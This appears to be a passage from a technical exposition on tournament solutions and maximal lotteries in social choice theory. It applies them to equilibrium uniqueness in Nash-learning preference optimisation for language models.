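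The Copeland set, which contains the alternatives with the most wins, is not stable. In the five-alternative example it is {a}, because a has three wins and no other alternative has more than two. If we remove e, which is not in the set, a and b have two wins each and the Copeland set becomes {a, b}. The bipartisan set is {a, b, d} with or without e.

If all members of a group of alternatives have the same results against every outsider, we can treat the group as one alternative. A composition-consistent rule first picks the best groups and then the best members of those groups. We found the lottery for the three-voter example in the same two steps.

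The Copeland set fails this condition too. After removing e from the five-alternative example, b and c both lose to a and beat d, so they form a group. The cycle of a, the group and d is symmetric, and b beats c, so a composition-consistent rule chooses {a, b, d}. The Copeland set leaves out d. If we also remove c, then a, b and d have one win each and are all in the Copeland set. Adding c, a weaker near-copy of b, eliminates d by giving a and b an extra win each.

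Monotonicity and stability together also provide some protection against manipulation. Suppose a voter prefers a new set to an old one only if each member of the new set is at least as good for that voter as every member of the old set, with at least one strict preference. Brandt proved that no voter can then improve the outcome of a monotonic and stable rule by misreporting. This protection is limited because voters cannot compare many pairs of sets in this way. Brandt and Geist proved, with the help of a computer, that if voters can compare more sets, as they could if a chairman with unknown preferences broke the ties, every rule that respects unanimous preferences is open to manipulation.

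The handbook chapter by Brandt and colleagues compares the rules as follows:

| Rule | Monotonic | Stable | Composition-consistent | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland set | yes | no | no | polynomial time |
| Top cycle | yes | yes | only in a weak form | polynomial time |
| Uncovered set | yes | no | yes | polynomial time |
| Minimal covering set | yes | yes | yes | polynomial time |
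| Bipartisan set | yes | yes | yes | polynomial time |
| Banks set | yes | no | yes | NP-complete |
| Tournament equilibrium set | no | no | yes | NP-hard |

### How hard the sets are to find

Linear programming finds the bipartisan set in polynomial time. Deciding whether a given alternative belongs to the Banks set is NP-hard even with only five voters, and the same problem for the tournament equilibrium set is NP-hard even with only seven.

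A single member of the Banks set is easy to find by going through the alternatives in any order and keeping each one that beats all those kept so far. The last one kept is in the Banks set. Finding the whole set is hard because the number of chains can grow exponentially.

The bipartisan set also helps to compute the minimal covering set. Brandt and Fischer's algorithm starts with the bipartisan set and finds all the alternatives outside it that remain uncovered when added to it one at a time. It then adds the bipartisan set of these alternatives and repeats the process with the enlarged set until it finds none.

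All these algorithms assume that we already know which alternative wins each comparison. If each comparison requires a survey or an experiment, the number of comparisons may matter more than the computing time. Dey (2018), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, shows that finding the bipartisan set can require a fixed share of all comparisons. Suppose there are two groups of n alternatives, with n odd, that every alternative has as many wins as losses within its group, and that every comparison made so far between the groups has favoured the first. If the remaining ones do too, every alternative in the first group beats every alternative in the second, and the bipartisan set is the first group. But if fewer than half of the n² comparisons between the groups are known and all the others favour the second group, the bipartisan set must include some of the second group's members. An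 algorithm therefore has to make at least n²/2 of these comparisons, about a quarter of all the pairs. By contrast, fewer than two comparisons per alternative are enough to find a Condorcet winner or establish that there is none.

### The most selective stable rule

The minimal covering set and the rule that always chooses every alternative both have all the properties in the table that the bipartisan set has. The bipartisan set differs from both in choosing fewer alternatives. In *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) proved that, for any number of alternatives, no stable tournament solution chooses fewer on average when all tournaments are weighted equally.

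Their proof reverses only the results involving one alternative, a. They show that a stable rule must choose a before the reversal, after it, or both times. Suppose the rule chose a neither time. We make two copies, X and Y, of the tournament without a, and set the results between them so that each member of one copy has the same results against the other copy as a had against the rest, either before or after the reversal. If we add any single member of Y to X, the rule does not choose it, so by stability the choice is the same as from X alone. All these menus therefore have the same choice, and by stability so does their union, which is X and Y together. The choice from X and Y together thus lies entirely in X. By the same argument it lies entirely in Y, which is impossible.

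A stable rule chooses a in at least one tournament of each pair of original and reversed tournaments, so it chooses each alternative in at least half of all tournaments. The bipartisan set contains a in exactly one tournament of each pair, because the reversal changes the sign of a's expected margin in the membership test, and parity ensures that this margin is never 0. This gives another proof that the bipartisan set contains half of the alternatives on average. By contrast, the minimal covering set, the Banks set and the uncovered set almost always contain every alternative in large random tournaments.

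The same construction produced the first explicit tournament in which the tournament equilibrium set is not stable. A computer search found a tournament with 13 alternatives, one of which is outside the set both before and after the reversal. Combining two copies of the other 12 alternatives gives a counterexample with 24 alternatives.

Brandt and colleagues also characterise the bipartisan set as the unique most selective rule that is stable, monotonic, composition-consistent and regular. Regularity means that the rule chooses every alternative whenever each has as many wins as losses. Without monotonicity, a rule that reverses every result and takes the bipartisan set of the reversed tournament would also qualify. That rule would elect any alternative that loses to all the others.

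How strongly the characterisation supports the bipartisan set depends on how convincing its conditions are. Stability and monotonicity are easy to defend, but the paper concedes that regularity has less appeal. Regularity and composition-consistency may also be unnecessary. In computer experiments with up to seven alternatives, the bipartisan set was the only stable and monotonic rule that chose each alternative in exactly one tournament of every pair. The measure of selectivity is also debatable, because real elections rarely resemble a randomly drawn tournament.

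### From counting wins to the bipartisan set

*Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt, 2008) connects the bipartisan set with the Copeland set. The method starts from a simple rule and looks for a set B such that the rule chooses all of B when only B is available and rejects any single outside alternative added to B. The smallest such set is the minimal covering set if the starting rule is the uncovered set, and the top cycle if the rule excludes only an alternative that loses to all the others.

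Some tournaments have no set with both properties, so the Copeland set needs a modification. Brandt lets us replace each alternative with a group of copies whose results among themselves are symmetric, such as a cycle of three. In every tournament, the bipartisan set is then the only set that has both properties for some choice of group sizes.

The three-voter example illustrates this. Among its five alternatives, d has three wins, a, b and c have two each, and e has one, so the Copeland set is {d}. Replacing d and e with a cycle of three copies each gives nine alternatives, each with four wins and four losses, so the Copeland set contains all nine. The group sizes for d, e, a, b and c are now 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, proportional to their probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/9.

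This works in general because the probabilities in a tournament are ratios of odd integers. We can therefore choose odd group sizes in the same proportions, and for every odd size there is a symmetric tournament in which all members have equal records. An outsider has too few wins to enter the Copeland set exactly if it loses to more than half of the copies, that is, if it loses to the lottery.

### What the support leaves out

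The bipartisan set shows which alternatives have positive probability in the maximal lottery, but not how much each has. In the three-voter example, the bipartisan set and the top cycle both contain all five alternatives, although the maximal lottery gives d three times the probability of a. An even lottery over the five is not maximal, because d beats three of the other four alternatives and loses to one, which gives the even lottery an expected margin of (1 − 3)/5 = −2/5 against d.

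The probabilities also do not rank the alternatives by strength. According to the handbook chapter, narrowing the bipartisan set down to the alternatives with the highest probability gives a rule that is not monotonic, so an alternative can drop out of the chosen set by gaining a win.

A learning process can also find the support without finding the probabilities. Laslier and Laslier study an urn with balls in a different colour for each alternative. At each step, they draw two balls at random, compare their alternatives and add a ball in the winner's colour. With probability 1, the share of every alternative outside the bipartisan set goes to 0, but the other shares may never converge. In a cycle of three alternatives with a very large number of balls, the product of the three shares stays almost constant. This product is largest when the shares are equal, so shares that start out unequal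 circle around 1/3 without getting closer to it.

Drawing three balls instead of two solves this problem. The winner of the first comparison is then compared with the third alternative, and the final winner gets the extra ball. In the cycle of three, the product of the shares now rises until each is 1/3. Laslier and Laslier prove that in every tournament the shares converge with probability 1 to the equilibrium lottery, as long as the urn starts with at least one ball of each colour.

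## Counting the size of majorities or only their direction

The bipartisan set comes from the tournament game, in which the two parties care only about winning. If each party instead wants to win by as many votes as possible, the payoffs are the margins, and the equilibrium is a maximal lottery in the usual sense. NLHF also uses the sizes of majorities, because a response that 90% of people prefer to its rival earns more than one that 51% prefer. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which evaluates language models with maximal lotteries, uses "bipartisan set" differently, for what Dutta and Laslier call the essential set of the margin game.

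### Fishburn's family of games

Fishburn's definition of 1984 covers both games and infinitely many others. It applies a function τ to every margin before solving the game. The function must be odd, meaning that τ(−k) = −τ(k), so that the matrix stays skew-symmetric. It must also never decrease, and τ(1) = 1 fixes the scale. A lottery p is maximal for τ if

Σₓ p(x) τ(M(x,y)) ≥ 0 for every y.

Setting τ to the sign function gives the tournament game, and τ(k) = k gives the margin game. A steeper function such as τ(k) = k³ puts even more weight on large majorities.

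In the five-voter example, τ changes only the size of b's win over c, from 3 to τ(3). The formula for a cycle of three then gives the lottery

(τ(3), 1, 1)/(τ(3) + 2).

The probability of a is therefore 1/3 with signs, 3/5 with margins and 27/29 with cubed margins.

Brandl and colleagues give an example in which the difference matters more. Of 100 voters, 49 rank c, a, b, 48 rank a, b, c, and 3 rank b, c, a. Alternative a beats b by 94 votes, b beats c by 2, and c beats a by 4. The sign lottery selects b with probability 1/3, although 97 voters prefer a to b. The margin lottery selects a with probability 2%, b with 4%, and c with 94%.

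Most choices of τ make the lottery depend on the number of voters as well as on their opinions. For example, if τ(k) = (k + 1)/2 for positive k, alternative a gets probability 1/2 with the five voters but 7/13 with two copies of the same electorate. The sign function and powers of k avoid this, because copying the electorate multiplies all the transformed margins by the same factor.

### Two supports with nothing in common

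With three alternatives and no ties, τ never affects the support. If there is a Condorcet winner, its row stays positive under every τ, so it gets probability 1. Otherwise the majorities form a cycle, and the probabilities of a, b and c are proportional to τ(M(b,c)), τ(M(c,a)) and τ(M(a,b)). All three numbers are positive, so the support is {a, b, c}.

With six alternatives, the two supports can be disjoint. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton published the following margins in 1994, and De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon (2000), in *Choosing from a weighted tournament*, use them again:

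| M | a | b | c | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| **b** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| **c** | 1 | −1 | 0 | −9 | 1 | 1 |
| **x** | −1 | −1 | 9 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| **y** | 9 | −1 | −1 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| **z** | −1 | 9 | −1 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

All the margins are odd, so each game has exactly one maximal lottery. An electorate of 101 voters could produce the table, with the narrowest majorities at 51 to 50 and the widest at 55 to 46.

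The alternatives a, b and c form a symmetric cycle, and so do x, y and z. Against x, y and z, each of a, b and c wins two contests by 1 vote and loses one by 9. If only the direction counts, the even lottery over a, b and c has an expected payoff of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 against each of x, y and z, so it is the maximal lottery. If the size counts, the even lottery over x, y and z wins by (9 − 1 − 1)/3 = 7/3 votes on average against each of a, b and c, so it is the maximal lottery instead.

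For a general τ, the outcome depends on whether τ(9) is below or above 2. If τ(9) = 2, both lotteries are maximal. In Dutta and Laslier's example with majorities of variable size α, the outcome also switches at α = 2.

In the tournament, b covers x because b beats x and both alternatives that x beats, c and y. Similarly, c covers y and a covers z, so the margin lottery gives positive probability only to covered alternatives. Being covered no longer rules them out when margins count, because x beats c by 9 votes while b beats c by only 1.

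Brandl and colleagues found only a handful of disjoint supports in millions of simulated electorates. They also report that the two supports almost always coincide, mainly because Condorcet winners are common, but that they coincide less often when there are many alternatives. With 21 alternatives and 501 voters, the sign lottery's support contained five or more alternatives in 31.4% of electorates and the margin lottery's in 21.3%, so the supports differed in at least a tenth of electorates.

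### Where every version of the support must lie

When there are no ties, the support lies in the top cycle T for every τ. Suppose a lottery p gives some probability to alternatives outside T. If it gives none to T, every member of T beats it. Otherwise, let q be the part of p inside T, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. The part of p inside T has the same proportions as q, so it draws with q, while the part outside T loses to q. Therefore p loses to q and is not maximal. This argument uses only the directions of the majorities and the skew-symmetry of the payoffs.

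A second bound uses a weighted form of covering, in which x covers y if x beats y and x's margin against every third alternative is at least as large as y's. Since τ never decreases, these inequalities also hold for the transformed margins. Every version of the support therefore lies in the minimal covering set that this relation defines. Neither bound excludes anything in the six-alternative example, because each set contains both supports, which together include all six alternatives.

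De Donder and colleagues compared the four tournament solutions in the inclusion chain with versions based on margins. Margins contain more information than directions, so one might expect the margin versions to be more selective. Only the top cycle behaves this way:

| Solution | How its two versions compare |
|---|---|
| Top cycle | the margin version lies inside the sign version |
| Uncovered set | the sign version lies inside the margin version |
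| Minimal covering set | the sign version lies inside the margin version |
| Bipartisan set | the two versions can be disjoint |

Counting the size of majorities makes covering harder, so the uncovered set grows. Suppose a beats b, c and d by 1 vote each, and b, c and d form a cycle with margins of 5. Although a is the Condorcet winner, it does not cover b in the weighted sense, because b beats c by 5 and a beats c by only 1. The weighted uncovered set therefore contains all four alternatives, while the maximal lottery still always picks a. Dutta and Laslier show that even the weighted minimal covering set can include an alternative that loses to all the others.

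The margin version of the top cycle is the smallest set such that, for every alternative outside it, some lottery on the set has a higher expected margin against each member of the set. In the six-alternative example, this set is {x, y, z}. Alternative a, which is outside the set, has margins of 1, −9 and 1 against x, y and z, while a lottery that picks y 30% of the time and z 70% of the time has expected margins of 2, −3.5 and 1.5.

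The inclusion chain breaks too. The support of the margin lottery lies in the weighted versions of both the top cycle and the minimal covering set, but neither of those sets always contains the other. De Donder and colleagues also considered three rules that do not come from these games:

- Borda's rule picks the alternative with the most pairwise votes in total.
- Kemeny's rule picks the top of the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes.
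- The Kramer–Simpson rule picks the alternative whose worst defeat is the smallest.

Each of these rules sometimes chooses only alternatives outside the support of the margin lottery, so voting rules can disagree even when they all use the sizes of majorities.

### Reasons to count the margins

Brandl and colleagues proved that the margin lottery is the only member of Fishburn's family that is always efficient, meaning that no other lottery is better for some voters and at least as good for all the rest. To see why it is efficient, suppose that every voter is at least as likely to prefer the outcome of a lottery q to that of p as the reverse, and that this is strictly more likely for some voter. Adding up over the voters gives q a positive expected margin against p, so p is not maximal. The addition works because a margin, unlike its sign, is a sum over voters.

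Their counterexample for counting only the direction of majorities has five voters and nine alternatives, a to i. The majorities form three cycles arranged in a larger cycle, so the lottery based on direction alone gives each alternative probability 1/9. Yet every voter ranks g, h and i each directly below a different one of d, e and f. Moving all the probability of g, h and i to d, e and f therefore improves the lottery for all five voters. No such failure occurred in their simulations.

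Using only the signs of the margins also violates population-consistency, which requires that a lottery chosen by two separate electorates remains a choice when they merge. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove that the rule returning all maximal lotteries of the margin game is the only one that satisfies both this property and composition-consistency. For example, suppose three voters who rank b, a, c; a, c, b; and c, b, a join the five-voter example. Their majorities form a cycle in the opposite direction, so the sign lottery is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for each group. Among all eight voters, b beats c by 2 and a ties with both, so the even lottery loses to b and is no longer chosen.

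The sign lottery has practical advantages. It requires only the winner of each comparison, and a single voter can affect it only by changing a majority, which is rarely possible in a large electorate. By contrast, Brandl and colleagues prove that if every possible ranking occurs and each alternative loses to some other, some voter can get a margin lottery they prefer by misreporting. When there is a Condorcet winner, no voter can gain this way under any τ.

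### Which uniqueness results survive

The results that use only skew-symmetry hold for every τ. A maximal lottery always exists, and the maximal lotteries form a polytope. A unique maximal lottery is quasi-strict and has a support of odd size. If there are several maximal lotteries, some even-sized principal submatrix of the transformed matrix is singular.

The parity proof applies to an odd electorate with strict preferences only if τ maps odd integers to odd integers, as the sign function, k and k³ all do. The function τ(k) = (k + 1)/2 does not, since τ(3) = 2. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle with margins of 1, a and b each beat d by 1, and d beats c by 3. Under this τ, the transformed margins are half of those in the fourteen-voter table, so there are infinitely many maximal lotteries even though every original margin is odd.

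When only the direction of each majority counts, the sign lottery is unique for any number of voters, as long as there are no ties. The fourteen-voter electorate has a segment of maximal lotteries in the margin game, but its only sign lottery is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

Uniqueness for generic margins carries over to any smooth τ with a positive slope, because the transformed margins still have a density. It can fail for step functions. If narrow wins count 1 and landslides count 2, the pattern in the last example produces several maximal lotteries whenever d beats c by a landslide and the other wins are narrow. The set of matrices with this pattern has positive volume.

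### Transformed preferences in language-model training

In AI alignment, the same question arises for NLHF, whose payoff is the preference probability itself. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) argues that the preference data do not single out this payoff, and that any strictly increasing function of the probability would also respect the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, where preferences depend only on a score for each response, the choice of function does not change the best policy against a fixed opponent. The choice can matter when preferences form cycles.

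Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, determined which payoffs preserve which properties. They replace the preference probability t by Ψ(t) and take the policy that maximises its worst-case payoff. Earlier, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) had studied the case Ψ(t) = t. Assuming no ties, they prove:

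- The policy always answers with a Condorcet winner, when there is one, exactly if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2 and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.
- If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the policy always stays within the top cycle exactly if, in addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

The first condition is enough because a player who picks the Condorcet winner earns at least Ψ(1/2) against any opponent, and any other policy earns less than Ψ(1/2) against an opponent who picks the winner. Ψ need not be increasing, so a 60% majority could give a higher payoff than a 90% one. The second condition is the oddness of Fishburn's τ, with 1/2 in place of 0. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) restates both conditions.

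| Payoff Ψ(t) | Keeps a Condorcet winner | Stays in the top cycle |
|---|---|---|
| t (NLHF) | yes | yes |
| log(t/(1 − t)) | yes | yes |
| one value for any win, another for any loss | yes | yes |
| log t | yes | no |
| t² | yes | no |

The log-odds in the second row generalise RLHF, because under the Bradley–Terry model they equal the difference between two responses' scores.

The last two rows can fail badly, as we can show by putting numbers into two constructions by Shi and colleagues. Suppose three responses form a cycle of 90% majorities, and 60% of people prefer each of them to a fourth. With the payoff log t, the policy always gives the fourth response, which loses to all the others. Its worst payoff is log 0.4, or about −0.92, whereas each of the other three averages −1.03 against an opponent who mixes those three evenly. Under the logarithm, a heavy defeat lowers the average payoff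 more than a big win raises it, so a response that always loses narrowly is the safest choice.

For t², take two such cycles and let 55% of people prefer every response in the first to every response in the second. The average payoff is higher when both players choose from the same cycle than when they choose from different ones. The first player therefore wants to match the opponent's cycle and the second wants to avoid it, as in matching pennies. The resulting policy picks a response from the losing cycle 26% of the time.

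In practice, a trained preference model supplies the probabilities, and Shi and colleagues treat its errors as another transformation. A Condorcet winner is still selected if the model gets the direction of every majority right and gives each response probability 1/2 against itself. For the selected responses to stay in the top cycle, the model's probabilities for y over y′ and for y′ over y must also sum to 1. They note that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

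Payoffs that meet both conditions can still produce policies with no response in common. Suppose a preference model reproduces the six-alternative pattern with probabilities of 65% for the wins by 1, 79% for the wins by 9 and 55% for the wins within each cycle. Under NLHF, two narrow wins outweigh one large loss, since 0.15 + 0.15 > 0.29, so the policy mixes a, b and c evenly. If the payoffs are log-odds, each narrow win counts for 0.62 and the large loss for 1.32. The loss then outweighs the two wins, since 0.62 + 0.62 < 1.32, and the policy mixes x, y and z instead.

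No smooth Ψ makes the policy reproduce the spread of opinion in general. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, a policy that matched their preferences would give it 51% of the time, but every payoff that keeps a Condorcet winner makes the policy give it 100% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove more broadly that no payoff can make every possible target the unique equilibrium policy if it depends smoothly on the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities and is constant whenever both players choose the same response. A payoff that can also depend on the total number of possible responses can do so, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

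## When preference data for language models give one equilibrium

In NLHF, each prompt defines a separate game. If a policy's distribution over responses can be chosen independently for each prompt, the policy is an equilibrium exactly when that distribution is a maximal lottery for every prompt that can occur. So if even one of these prompts has two maximal lotteries, the equilibrium policy is not unique. How likely this is depends on whether the payoffs come from raw labels or from a preference model trained on them.

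### Odd numbers of labels

Suppose n annotators compare responses y and y′, and w of them choose y. The win rate of y is w/n, and its margin as a fraction of the labels is (2w − n)/n. NLHF's payoff is half this fraction, and halving all the payoffs doesn't change the equilibria.

If every pair has an odd number of labels, every margin is a ratio of two odd integers, even when some pairs have more labels than others. The least common multiple of the label counts is also odd, so multiplying every margin by it gives odd integers. By the parity theorem for odd electorates, the game therefore has exactly one equilibrium.

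For example, suppose 2 of 3 annotators prefer a to b, 4 of 5 prefer b to c, and 4 of 7 prefer c to a. The vote differences are 1, 3 and 1, and dividing each by its number of annotators gives 1/3, 3/5 and 1/7. Multiplying these fractions by 105 gives 35, 63 and 15, so the equilibrium gives a, b and c probabilities 63/113, 15/113 and 35/113. Using the vote differences as payoffs instead gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, as in the five-voter example. The equilibrium is unique either way, but vote differences give more weight to pairs with more labels.

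With one label per pair, every margin is +1 or −1, so the game is a tournament game and the support of its equilibrium is the bipartisan set. Taking the majority of an odd number of labels for each pair also gives margins of +1 or −1. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects reduce several labels to the majority's choice before fitting a reward model. If NLHF used such data directly as payoffs, the size of each majority would not affect the equilibrium.

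A unique equilibrium of the labels can still be far from the population's equilibrium. Suppose 60% of people prefer response a to b, 80% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. The population's equilibrium picks a with probability 60% and b and c with probability 20% each. Now suppose each pair gets one label from a random person. The labels form a cycle with probability 32%, in which case their equilibrium picks each response with probability 1/3. Otherwise one response wins both its comparisons, and the equilibrium always picks it. That response is b with probability 32%, a with probability 24%, and c with probability 12%. Every possible dataset therefore has exactly one equilibrium, but none of these equilibria matches the population's.

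### Even counts, neutral labels and missing pairs

When each pair has an even number of labels, 24 labels in total are enough to produce infinitely many equilibria. One example has four responses, a, b, c and d, and four labels for each of the six pairs. Response a beats b and d, b beats c and d, and c beats a, each by 3 labels to 1, while d beats c by 4 to 0. The margins are 1/2 for the five narrow wins and 1 for d's win over c. These are the fourteen-voter margins divided by four, so the equilibria again form a segment, although no pair ties. Adding a fifth strict label to every pair would leave exactly one equilibrium.

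Ties are also common when each pair of responses has few labels. If 60% of people prefer one response to another, two random labels split evenly 48% of the time, and four split evenly 35% of the time.

Each "no preference" label changes whether the number of strict labels on a pair is odd or even. If one of five annotators is neutral on every pair and the other four vote as above, the margins are 2/5 and 4/5, and the segment of equilibria returns. With two neutral labels out of five, the equilibrium would still be unique, because three strict labels remain. If neutral labels count as half a vote for each response, they stay in the denominator, so the total number of labels on each pair must also be odd. The total doesn't have to be odd if neutral labels are dropped.

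Most pairs of responses have no labels, and setting their win rate to one half gives them a margin of 0. Suppose annotators compare only two pairs, preferring a to b and c to d. Then any mixture of a and c is an equilibrium.

The same problem arises whenever the responses fall into two groups with no labelled comparisons between them. An equilibrium of the game restricted to either group ties with every response in the other, so it is also an equilibrium of the whole game, which therefore has at least two. A unique equilibrium thus requires labelled comparisons that link all the responses, and linking m responses takes at least m − 1 pairs. That many pairs are enough if one response is compared with every other and always wins, because ties among the losers don't affect the equilibrium. With eight responses, 7 of the 28 pairs can be enough.

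*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* and Shi and colleagues both assume that no two responses tie, and both note that an odd number of labellers guarantees this. The 24 labels show that the absence of ties does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, and the first paper accordingly proves uniqueness only for prompts with a Condorcet winner. If an odd number of labellers all have strict preferences, however, the equilibrium is unique for every prompt, which is a stronger result than either paper uses.

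### Learned preference models

A trained preference model estimates a real-valued probability for each missing comparison. If it could set each pair's probability independently, its margins would be generic and the equilibrium would almost always be unique. If a judge model reports only round percentages, the margins are again multiples of a fixed step, and their parity matters for uniqueness.

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out another problem with models that read two responses one after the other. Their output depends on the order of the responses, so the probabilities for y over y′ and for y′ over y may not add up to 1. If they don't, the game is no longer symmetric, and a unique equilibrium can have a support of even size, as in matching pennies. Averaging the model's judgments over both orders restores the symmetry.

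Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response y with the highest score r(y) beats all the others, so it is a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium is unique. If several responses tie for the highest score, every mixture of them is an equilibrium.

Scores cannot represent cycles. A model that reads every pair can, but comparing K responses takes about K²/2 evaluations. Zhang and colleagues designed a model that handles cycles and processes each response only once. Their General Preference Model assigns each response a vector v(y) with 2k coordinates, called an embedding. It computes the score of y against y′ as

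s(y, y′) = ⟨R v(y), v(y′)⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product and R rotates each successive pair of coordinates by 90 degrees. Exchanging the responses changes the sign of s, so the scores form a skew-symmetric matrix, and its rank is at most 2k. The probability that y beats y′ is σ(s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. Bradley–Terry is the case of two coordinates (r(y), c) with the same positive constant c for every response.

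Zhang and colleagues tested embeddings with two, four, six and eight coordinates. On constructed three-way cycles, their model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. On RewardBench, a general test of preference models, the version based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 91.4% with two coordinates and 91.9% with eight. A few coordinates were therefore enough, and with so few, a large set of equilibria is possible.

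### Embeddings that surround the origin

Let the score itself be the payoff, and let N responses have embeddings v₁, …, v_N. The expected score of a lottery p against response j is

Σᵢ pᵢ⟨R vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ = ⟨R v̄, vⱼ⟩, where v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ.

The lottery p affects this result only through its average embedding v̄. If v̄ is 0, every response draws with p, so p is an equilibrium.

Say that the embeddings surround the origin if the origin lies strictly inside the solid that has them as its corners and inner points. Some lottery with only positive probabilities then has average embedding 0. The probabilities of such lotteries must satisfy 2k equations for the coordinates of v̄ and one equation for their sum. These equations are independent, because the embeddings extend in every direction around the origin. Small changes to the probabilities keep them positive, so the lotteries with v̄ = 0 form a polytope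 of dimension

N − 1 − 2k.

There are no other equilibria. One equilibrium uses every response, so every response draws with any other equilibrium q. R q̄ is therefore perpendicular to all the embeddings, so q̄ = 0. The formula agrees with the general dimension formula because the score matrix has rank 2k. The fourteen-voter table is an example with four responses in two dimensions.

This multiplicity persists under small changes to the embeddings, because embeddings that surround the origin still do so after any small enough change. That doesn't contradict generic uniqueness, because the margins in this model cannot vary independently. With 1,000 responses and eight coordinates each, 8,000 numbers determine 499,500 margins.

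If the embeddings do not surround the origin, there is generically one equilibrium. Every equilibrium p has v̄ ≠ 0 in this case, and each response that draws with p has an embedding perpendicular to R v̄. In general position, at most 2k − 1 embeddings satisfy this condition, so p uses at most 2k − 1 responses. A second equilibrium would require a singular even-sized principal submatrix among the responses that draw with p, and generic embeddings do not produce one with so few responses.

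The table applies both results to the dimensions that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Coordinates (2k) | Fewest responses that can give several equilibria | Dimension for 20 responses that surround the origin | Largest support if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| 8 | 10 | 11 | 7 |

A formula that J. G. Wendel proved in 1962 gives the chance that embeddings would surround the origin if their directions were independent and uniformly random. In eight dimensions, that chance is 50% for 16 responses and about 99.8% for 32.

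Trained embeddings are not random. If one response x loses to all the others, as a gibberish answer might, the score game generically has one equilibrium. In that case ⟨R vᵢ, vₓ⟩ is positive for every other i, so all the embeddings lie on one side of a plane through the origin or on the plane itself. A response that beats all the others has the same effect. Several equilibria are more plausible when the model compares only competent answers that differ in style or emphasis, with no overall best or worst.

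### Scores and win rates

Zhang and colleagues use the score as the payoff. Their training method maximises the expected score against an opponent, and they contrast this with earlier work that maximises the win rate. The score equals the log-odds log(t/(1 − t)) of a win rate t. Their published model normalises every embedding to length 1 and multiplies the score from each pair of coordinates by a non-negative factor that depends on the prompt. Neither step affects the argument as long as the factors are positive. If a factor is 0, its two coordinates no longer matter, and the polytope can gain two dimensions. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the unit-length embeddings and the same rotation, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the model with a general skew-symmetric matrix in place of R.

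Applying the sigmoid to the scores generally restores uniqueness. If we multiply all the embeddings by a growing constant, every win rate between two responses approaches 0 or 1, so the payoffs approach those of a tournament, up to a constant factor. The Pfaffians of a tournament's even-sized principal submatrices are odd, so they are not 0. The corresponding Pfaffians of the win-rate game are analytic functions of the embeddings, meaning that power series describe them locally, so each is either 0 everywhere or 0 only on a set of zero volume. The tournament limit rules out the first case. The win-rate game therefore has one equilibrium for almost all embeddings, whether or not they surround the origin.

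That equilibrium can be hard to distinguish from other lotteries. Take five embeddings spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Each response beats the next two, with scores of 0.951 and 0.588. In the score game, the equilibria form a pentagon. One corner gives one response 44.7%, two others 27.6% each, and the remaining two zero. After the sigmoid is applied, the only equilibrium is the lottery that gives each response 20%. Yet no response beats the corner lottery more than 50.3% of the time, because the sigmoid is nearly linear for small scores. An estimated preference model would need to be very accurate for this difference to be meaningful.

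With a linear link from scores to probabilities, the win rates themselves have low rank. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which the probability that y beats y′ is a function of φ(y)ᵀΘφ(y′), where φ(y) is a known list of features and Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix of rank at most 2r. The function can be the sigmoid or the linear function 1/2 + z. In the linear case, the equilibria of unregularised NLHF form a polytope of dimension N − 1 − 2r whenever Θ has rank 2r and the parts of the features that affect the score surround the origin.

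Lee and colleagues add a strongly convex penalty to the game, which makes its equilibrium unique. They prove that, with the penalty, a policy computed from an estimate of Θ falls short of equilibrium by an amount that shrinks with the square of the estimation error. Without the penalty, their bound shrinks only in proportion to the error.

### What NLHF papers assume

Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume strict preferences for most of their exposition and refer to "the" maximal lottery. The singular is correct if the number of voters is odd, but may not be if it is even. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* states uniqueness only for games with a Condorcet winner. Halpern and colleagues write that the maximal lottery is unique for generic margins and that "degenerate ties" can produce several. These ties must include coincidences like the one in the 24 labels, where no two responses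 tie.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues seem to contradict this in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025), writing that "general preference matrices typically have infinitely many NEs" (Nash equilibria). This is wrong for unrestricted real-valued matrices, almost all of which have exactly one equilibrium. It is right for score matrices whose embeddings surround the origin, and it can be right for sparse labels.

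Some proofs that training converges assume a unique equilibrium. Chen and colleagues study optimistic multiplicative weights, an algorithm that repeatedly raises the probability of responses that do well against the current policy and uses the latest result to anticipate the next. They want the final policy to converge because storing and averaging every earlier version of a language model would take a lot of memory and computation. According to their review, Daskalakis and Panageas proved such convergence in 2018 for games with a unique equilibrium, and Wei and colleagues showed in 2020, under the same assumption, that after an initial phase the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

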